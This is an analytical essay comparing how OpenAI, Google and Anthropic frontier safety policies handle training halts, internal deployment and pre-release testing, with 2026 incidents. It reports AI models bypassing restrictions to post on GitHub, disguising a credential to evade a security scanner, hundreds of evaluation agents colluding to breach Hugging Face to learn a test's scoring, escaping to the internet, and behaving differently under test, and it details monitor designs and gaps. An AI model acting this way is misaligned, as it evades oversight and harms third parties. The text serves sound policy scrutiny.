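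OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a leading developer can survive a short, partial pause on its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but it released Astra within weeks. Anthropic is concerned about a pause that lasts until the developer has solved a hard security problem, which could take far longer.

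### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI considers a model's cyber capability Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after internal evaluations and expert assessments.

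OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but it did not announce a general halt. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

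| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, including Astra | Smaller-scale work, once the pause ended |
| 7 August | Astra activities below the new security requirements | Astra activities that met them |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations; some Astra training |
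| 28 August | Some small experimental runs | The large run, intended for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | General access to the most advanced cyber abilities | Final preparations for release, on the day OpenAI designated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Advanced cyber access for most users | Release of Astra began |

The two-week pause is weak evidence that the halt clause had any effect, because OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for it at different times. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as a measure to harden its training infrastructure after the incident. Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the incident but reported that it covered "new model training", whereas OpenAI mentioned only reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.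 The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are better evidence, because the suspected Critical capability prompted them directly.

#### Whether a Critical standard came first

By 18 August OpenAI had published many of the requirements for work on Astra. Programs written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and a single break-in was not supposed to open a route to the internet. Detectors examined the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model processes) and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

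OpenAI published these requirements ten days before the large run restarted. It had not yet finished putting them in place, and it did not call them a Critical standard. It first set out safeguards as "required for critical capabilities" on 1 September, four days after the restart. These safeguards had to protect against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and OpenAI noted that the second danger applied to internal development as well as release.

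OpenAI also published some evidence that the safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests where a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. The framework sets no figure for what "sufficiently" minimises a risk, so outsiders cannot determine from these results whether Astra passed. The results are better evidence of how Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol than of how safe it is in absolute terms.

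OpenAI did not update its framework as early as it had expected, though it broke no promise. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August it announced only that it would revise it. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI applied the existing definition of Critical and mentioned no new version.

#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

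Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when Astra reached the threshold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stressed on 7 August that its assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical. If the duty to halt begins with a formal classification, it began on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that classification. OpenAI had described its safeguards by then, and it declared them sufficient in the same announcement. On that reading, OpenAI kept its promise without having to halt for any length of time.

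OpenAI's record looks worse if the duty begins when a model actually has the capability. Its evidence for the designation included attacks on a hardened browser and operating system through previously unknown flaws. Astra may well have been capable of such attacks on 7 August, and OpenAI continued some training after that date. In that case, OpenAI would have had to show that it had already specified a Critical standard, at least internally.

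The lenient reading fits the procedure in OpenAI's framework, where the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it lets a company postpone a halt by postponing its own decision. Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise, so "cannot rule out" would have been enough. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards even when the company only forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, and the August measures fit that rule well. They restricted a great deal of work on Astra but did not halt further development in the ordinary sense of the words.

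### Pauses after failures of containment

OpenAI's other training pauses followed security failures, which the halt clause does not mention. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

The framework did not require this. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the High level. Fortune reported that another model, unnamed and unreleased, had played a key role and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. For cyber capability at the High level, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but it does not require a halt. OpenAI had warned in the same part of the framework that a model able to bypass sandboxing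 or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. If OpenAI finds that safeguards are not working as expected, its only stated duty is to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The next pause came on 20 September, after a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives 1 October as the date training resumed. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It did not disclose the restart until 23 October.

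On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had decided to pause training, and to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". That phrase is broader than the framework's capability thresholds, since a model can fail such standards without reaching any threshold. The September pause appears to have been discretionary and prompted by an incident.

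Outsiders have limited means of checking whether the repairs justify a restart. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

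It is similarly unclear what role Anthropic's policy played in its pause in general releases, which does not by itself restrict training. Appendix A would require a delay only after certain findings about competitors, and Amodei's stated reason does not depend on any such finding. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause for safety reasons and to resume whenever it chooses.

### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

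On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced a companion document on its legal duties. By 18 August, it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way because models were reaching thresholds that OpenAI had largely imagined in 2023.

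A new version might include the practices that OpenAI described in November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains frontier models without live internet access. It has also built a control that, according to IT之家, can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order.

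Such controls apply whether or not a model has reached the Critical level, so they would cover an escape like the one in September. But the wording about oversight is looser than in version 2. OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 has the group review a capabilities report on every covered model before deployment.

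## Models used inside the company before release

A developer could keep its promises about how far it will train a model and whom it will offer the model to, and still use an untested model to work on its own code.

Many release safeguards are also poorly suited to internal use. Refusal training and account bans guard against hostile customers, but a company may want to give its researchers a version that refuses less. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products.

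According to IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk.

### What can go wrong

A model with that access can do damage if it acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to come mostly from AI systems that major AI companies use extensively in their own work. Such a system could manipulate how the company trains its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The harm might appear only in a later model, after the company has stopped using the one that caused it.

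Wider internal use also makes a model's weights easier to steal, because more people and programs can reach them. How far a company should guard against its own staff depends on what the model can do. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from many users getting access without safeguards. For models that can automate AI research, it now recommends industry-wide controls to keep even a malicious employee with the highest level of access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. These controls would also apply to the chief executive.

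Automated AI research can become dangerous even without outside users. OpenAI warns in its framework that a major acceleration in AI research could produce new risks faster than its oversight can identify them. Anthropic says that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, so it would have to consider whether they had manipulated the evidence.

### Which internal models the policies cover

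OpenAI's framework applies to any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", explicitly including significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. Every covered model must undergo automated capability evaluations before deployment, which for an internal agent means before employees start using it. As written, this is the earliest test that any of the three companies promises for an internal model.

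The trigger applies only to an agent with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, its record of planned safeguards and how well they work. A model that staff use only to answer questions may not count as an agentic system. OpenAI does not define "substantial", and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

At the High level, OpenAI also requires less for internal use than for release. In biology and chemistry, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For cyber capability, it requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", a clause that later featured in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. For AI self-improvement, where much of the danger arises inside the company, the table of thresholds lists only security controls. A more general clause requires sufficient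 safeguards before OpenAI deploys any High system and doesn't distinguish internal from external use, so it could be read strictly as requiring more than the table does.

Google defines high-risk internal deployments as uses, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research, that could enable severe threats. If the model has reached one of Google's levels for machine-learning research and misalignment, such a use can begin only after the appropriate governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

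A model that crosses Google's misuse threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks needs no deployment mitigations while it stays inside the company. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse it. These measures protect better against a malicious employee than against a model that carries out a cyberattack on its own initiative. Google's framework addresses the danger from the model itself through a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it could evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically and, if necessary, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

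Google's safeguards for internal use also depend on a capability assessment that may come too late. The company needs this assessment to know that a model has reached one of these levels, but it promises one only before the first external deployment. It may assess a model earlier, since it runs its wider risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, but it isn't obliged to do so before employees begin a high-risk use. The threshold for accelerating research cannot trigger safeguards before the internal use they are supposed to govern, because a model reaches it only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result.

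Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes models that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model that does most of the research while people approve each major step would probably fall outside that minimum, though Anthropic could still decide to include it.

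Anthropic's trigger for internal models does not cover weapons, although its trigger for public models does. If a new internal model were far better at helping to design a biological weapon but no better at research or sabotage, Anthropic would have no duty to publish anything about it until release.

Anthropic, too, must analyse and explain, and it can start using the model before doing so. Version 2.0 of its policy required access controls and monitoring for internal use of models under the ASL-3 standard. Under version 3.4, Anthropic describes its monitoring in Risk Reports and promises either to keep its practices consistent with that description or to report changes.

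| | OpenAI version 2 | Google 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings internal use into scope | An agent that substantially advances the frontier | A high-risk use of a model at a research or misalignment level | Risks from misalignment or automated research well above those already analysed |
| Test promised before internal use | Yes, for covered agents | No, only before external deployment | No |
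| What the company must do | Evaluate, then apply any safeguards the result requires | Find the remaining risk acceptable before the use begins | Publish an analysis |
| Who decides | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides | "Appropriate governance function" | Anthropic; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports |

### Anthropic's 30-day clause

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. That determination may come long after employees first used the model.

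Suppose employees start using a model on 1 April and Anthropic makes its determination on 20 May. It then has to publish by 19 June, which is 79 days after use began. The first 49 of those days count towards no deadline. If the determination comes later, the publication date moves with it:

| Determination | Latest publication date | Days since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1 May | 30 |
| 20 May | 19 June | 79 |
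| 1 August | 31 August | 152 |
| Never | None | No limit |

The policy sets no deadline after first use for Anthropic to make the determination, and no test result that would force it to decide. As with OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical, a company can postpone the duty by postponing its own determination. It has some reason to do so, since the determination obliges it to publish an analysis of a product it has not announced.

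The regular Risk Reports, due every three to six months, only partly fill this gap. In the same example, suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 June, covering its models as of 10 May. The model was in use on 10 May and Anthropic reached its finding before publication, so the report must include the model, 18 days ahead of the separate deadline. If Anthropic reaches its finding on 2 June, it can leave the model out of the report and publish the analysis as late as 2 July, 92 days after first use.

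Later checks also depend on Anthropic finding that a model poses greater risks. Only models with such a finding are "covered models", and Anthropic's next Risk Report must review any decisions to deploy them internally since the last report and discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable. Anthropic also commissions a third party to review its compliance roughly once a year. The reviewer could check whether an analysis appeared within 30 days of a finding. It would have more trouble criticising a late finding, because the policy sets no deadline for one and the review concerns procedure rather than substance.

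There is a good reason not to start the 30-day countdown at first use. Developers produce many versions of a model and may learn what a version can do only by working with it, so Anthropic would have to write analyses of versions that turned out to be unremarkable. A deadline for the determination itself would avoid most of that work. If the limit were 14 days from first use, Anthropic would have to decide by 15 April in the example above and publish any analysis by 15 May.

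California law may impose its own timetable, since it requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. The 30-day clause matters most for models that stay inside the company for a long time, because Anthropic has to publish an analysis anyway when it releases a significantly more capable model.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 a limited group inside OpenAI was using a model under monitoring when it began to fail in important ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, concerns this general-purpose model, which was designed to work without supervision for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

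This model differed from earlier ones mainly in its persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked it to improve the training of a small language model on a public benchmark and told it to post the results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it found a way through the restrictions that should have kept it off the site. The conflicting instructions partly explain why it tried to post there, but they do not justify bypassing the restrictions.

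OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not withdraw the idea, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions. One of the later record entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. OpenAI's unreleased model had thus soon influenced work outside the company.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past it and stated that this was its purpose. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss such a sequence.

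OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer periods, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session so far and can interrupt it. It then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. One was a failed attempt to connect to other employees' computing resources without a good reason. OpenAI cautioned that a replayed model might not attempt the same action again. It restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement and reported no serious circumvention since.

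OpenAI regards the episode as support for gradual deployment, and the argument is persuasive, though limited. A rule requiring a test before first use would not have been enough, because OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The company limited the damage by starting with few users, watching them and being able to stop the deployment.

However, its framework did not clearly require those precautions. Misalignment safeguards for internal use become mandatory at the High level of cyber capability, and then only for large-scale deployments. OpenAI treats the ability to undermine safeguards as a research category. If it finds that ability in a model at the High or Critical level in biology, cyber or self-improvement, its argument that the safeguards are sufficient must hold despite that ability. A persistent model below those levels could break out of a restricted environment without triggering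 that duty. OpenAI also had no deadline for telling the public, and it disclosed the pause only after restoring access.

### Harm during testing

The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, before the models involved could have been reviewed for practical use by staff. It ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible and also published its reassuring account of the long-running model. That account covered only one model in limited use by employees, so it offered no assurance about evaluations.

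An independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than steal the answers. If so, an ordinary incentive to do well on a test was enough to lead hundreds of agents to enter another company's systems.

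Clauses about internal deployment would probably not have covered this evaluation. In the stages OpenAI described in November, testing is part of research and comes before the review for internal deployment. Google defines internal deployment as a release to its employees for internal use. Anthropic's 30-day clause applies to an "internally deployed model", and a model under evaluation may not yet be one. Some security duties apply earlier, including OpenAI's controls for High models during development, but they do not depend on whether a particular test is dangerous.

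A thorough capability evaluation can also be riskier than normal use. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to obtain the same thing. This makes the result more reliable but removes a safeguard while the model attempts dangerous tasks. Critics of the policies often recommend earlier and more thorough testing, which would therefore require better containment during the tests.

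Other companies and agencies have reported or alleged further incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

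OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. By late October, according to The Tribune, it was monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing of models that match or exceed GPT-6 Astra in capability, as well as everything its staff did with Codex, its coding agent. These triggers are more precise than "substantial increase in the capability frontier" because they name a model for comparison or cover a whole category of use. In November OpenAI added that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. But OpenAI was describing a current practice, which it can change more easily than a clause in its framework.

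When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident under the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had ample time to intervene. The replay is limited evidence, though, because OpenAI ran it already knowing what had happened.

The September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet, was a better test because OpenAI had not chosen it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI could investigate while the run continued, but the model had already got out, so this kind of monitoring can shorten an escape but does not replace containment.

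### Evidence of testing before internal use

Outsiders know little about how often developers test a model before giving it to staff. In *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was that all the outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence had come before deployment. Another was that the outside tests had finished only after it. The question did not cover the companies' own tests, and the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

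System cards now include more tests that are relevant to internal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists several from the company's cards for GPT-6.2. They test whether an agent ignores explicit refusals of permission, attacks infrastructure outside its task, hides obstacles from the user, exposes sensitive data, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests are much closer to the failures of July than a test of biological knowledge is. But developers publish system cards at release, so the public sees the results only after any earlier internal use. Including a test in the card also does not show that the company ran it before employees had the model.

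Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants and found, contrary to its expectations, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores help a company compare models. They are less useful for predicting how often a particular model will misbehave once employees rely on it.

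Outside assessors have begun to examine internal use. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, plans to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will examine is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. It plans to publish a report on evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversion could be detected. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

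In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought they had much less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He pointed out that the assessors cannot access Slack and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations but cannot publish its results about models that exist only inside the company.

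## Evaluation before release

OpenAI and Google both promise to test a new frontier model before they release it to the public. Anthropic's current policy has no such clause, although until February 2026 the safeguards it required for a release depended on an assessment of the model's capabilities. The way OpenAI and Google define their terms can let a release go ahead without the full check, as can an exception in Google's policy.

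### OpenAI's two reports

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. They measure proxies for a dangerous ability, since testers cannot ask a novice to build a real weapon. The biological tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release of the agent. These tests check whether a model can give useful advice on a failed laboratory procedure and whether it can use tools, for instance to order materials online. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

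OpenAI compiles the results in a Capabilities Report and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group also considers how sound the test was, so a high score alone does not establish that the model has crossed a threshold. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model, but the framework sets no margin for a model that scores just below a threshold.

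A model that reaches the High level also needs a Safeguards Report. OpenAI lists how the release could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It matches each of these paths to harm with safeguards, presents evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level is sufficient, but the framework doesn't state any of these levels. The AI Lab Watch newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but argued that it wasn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally left out how much assurance OpenAI needed.

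The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing of the safeguards, or changes to the safeguards or the terms of release. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a release. The firmest part of the procedure is therefore the first step, the automated tests, which OpenAI has to run before it deploys a covered model. It can still release the model against the group's recommendation.

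### Google's alert thresholds

Google promises to run a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The assessment measures how close the model is to a critical capability level, the point at which it could contribute to severe harm. Since April 2026, Google has also used lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm from weapons and from models that might evade human control.

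The core of the assessment is a set of early warning evaluations, in which Google tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, based on test results, expert judgement or other information. A model that crosses this threshold may reach the critical level before the next assessment.

An alert does not block a release. Google first studies how close the model is to the critical level, then draws up a response plan, usually consisting mainly of safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an early test may turn out to be too easy. But Google does not promise to tell the public when it changes a threshold that a model has just crossed.

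For a model that has reached a critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case to support its estimate of the remaining risk. External deployment can begin only after the "appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable. A model at a tracked level needs the same finding but no safety case.

Google can take other companies' models into account when it estimates the remaining risk. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce such an adjustment or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

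In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member welcomed the tracked levels but found the framework's new governance section thin. The section names nobody who can block a deployment and does not explain what happens when internal teams disagree. To show that Google had skipped its final approval, an outsider would first have to find out who was supposed to give it.

### Anthropic's separation of reports from releases

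Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy linked assessment to new models and required the company to treat a notably more capable model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Leaving a test unfinished could therefore lead to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and says they "will not be published with each new model release". It wants them to be more thorough than its system cards and to remain useful for several months. This is a reasonable aim, but a calendar schedule does not specify what has to happen before a particular release.

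Anthropic must provide a separate analysis of a "significantly more capable" model "when we publicly deploy" it. This probably means the analysis appears with the release, since the parallel clause on internal models allows 30 days and this one allows none. Anthropic could hardly write a serious analysis without testing the model first, but the clause does not name any tests. Anthropic's example of such an analysis is an explanation of how the model's capabilities and tendencies change earlier analyses, and the detailed requirement to report evaluation results applies only to Risk Reports. A comparison with an earlier model, supported by partial results, might be enough.

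Version 3.4 does not require capability tests to finish before release. The closest it comes is a rule that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments". That rule requires some assessment to exist, but it could be an older one that covers similar models.

Anthropic does not have to publish anything when it releases a model that is not significantly more capable. Suppose it releases such a model on 3 May, then publishes a Risk Report on 1 June that covers its models as of 2 May, the earliest date allowed. The report can omit the new model, and the next report is not due until 1 December, 212 days after the release. Anthropic usually publishes a system card much sooner, but version 3.4 mentions system cards without requiring them.

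The wording also leaves a gap for models that Anthropic first uses internally. The clause compares a new release with models for which Anthropic has publicly analysed risks from weapons, misalignment "or" automated research. Suppose Anthropic publishes an analysis of an internal model's potential for sabotage and then releases that model. Read literally, the clause requires no new analysis, because the release is no more capable than a model already analysed, even though Anthropic has never discussed the weapons risk. That reading would defeat the clause's purpose, and the next Risk Report would have to cover the model anyway, but replacing "or" with "and" would remove the problem.

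Weapons safeguards give some protection even if the tests are late. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, so these do not depend on new test results for every model. A late test matters more at the next threshold, for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon, because Anthropic must recognise that a model has reached that threshold before it can extend its protections to more uses as planned.

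| | OpenAI version 2 | Google 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests promised before release | Automated evaluations of covered models | Critical capability assessment of new frontier models, with an exception for low-risk deployments | None specified |
| Further documents | Safeguards Report at the High level | Safety case at a critical level | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
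| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Regular publication | Results for "major deployments" | None promised | Risk Report every three to six months |

### Which releases get the full check

As with internal agents, OpenAI has to test a release only if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers. The company therefore has to estimate a model's capabilities before deciding whether to test it. The text removes most of this uncertainty for the most capable models by giving "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally as an example of a release that qualifies. The company has more discretion over smaller models and those behind the frontier.

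Referring to existing Safeguards Reports lets OpenAI avoid repeating work, since it can reuse safeguards built for one model at the High level for a similar one. But the old report fits the new model only if the two have similar abilities, which is partly what the tests would establish. OpenAI also does not ordinarily require extra safety measures for smaller or adapted versions of a model it found to be below the High level, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability.

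Google defines a frontier model partly as one whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". A specialised model could be less capable overall than Google's best general model and still be dangerous in one field. Google may run a lighter check on models outside the frontier to see whether they need the full assessment, but it does not promise to.

The word "new" narrows the duty further. Google treats different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It therefore promises an assessment unconditionally only for the first external deployment from each run. Later versions get a full assessment only if Google finds they have changed enough.

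Google can also skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. But the governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" one of the levels, so Google has to assume that the untested model might be dangerous and justify the release on other grounds, such as who will have access. The exception also refers to a safety case where a model has reached a critical level. It allows outside testers, who often find problems that a company's own staff miss, to examine an early model before Google finishes its assessment.

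The limits of the exception are vague, however. Google describes these deployments as small, private releases to "particular external groups or organizations", but sets no time limit or maximum number of users, so a release to one organisation could reach thousands of employees. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. A model that needed ASL-3 safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming before general release, but access controls and monitoring were enough for release to sufficiently trusted users.

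A second problem with Google's exception is that it may leave a model's public release without a required assessment. Google's glossary counts low-risk releases as external deployments. If Google gives a model to ten trusted testers in March and to the public in May, the March release is literally the "first external deployment", and the exception covers it. The public release is then neither the first deployment nor the deployment of a later version, so the framework does not clearly require an assessment in May. Google almost certainly means the exception to postpone the assessment rather than cancel it. It could say so by promising an assessment before the first deployment that is not low-risk.

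### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document describing the model and its safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it intended to publish a card once the model became generally available. The public had to wait for the results, but the delay is not evidence that Google tested late.

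Google's framework did not require it to publish the card by the release date. Version 2.0, which was in force at the time, did not commit Google to publishing a model card, and neither does version 3.1. Google's current disclosure clause covers a much rarer situation. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

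Under version 3.1, Google would have to complete its critical capability assessment before a release like the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even if it called the release experimental. Members of the public could use that version, so it would not count as a small, private deployment. Google could still publish the results weeks after the release or not at all.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework and promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release".

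The timing makes the promise awkward, but OpenAI did not break it if GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, as the company said. Whether it was one is hard to judge, because OpenAI did not define a frontier model in either document. OpenAI listed six earlier releases for which it had published findings, including GPT-4o and the smaller o3-mini, and it had presented GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o. A model can be better than an older frontier model and still be behind the current frontier, and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, but a reader of the list could still reasonably have expected a card for GPT-4.1.

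Version 2 would not clearly have required a system card for GPT-4.1 either. In it, OpenAI promises to publish information about its results for "major deployments", again without defining the term, and it may summarise or redact those results. The duty to test is separate from the duty to publish. If GPT-4.1 had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addressed, version 2 would have required a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group and not to the public. The missing system card therefore does not show whether OpenAI ran the tests.

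### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

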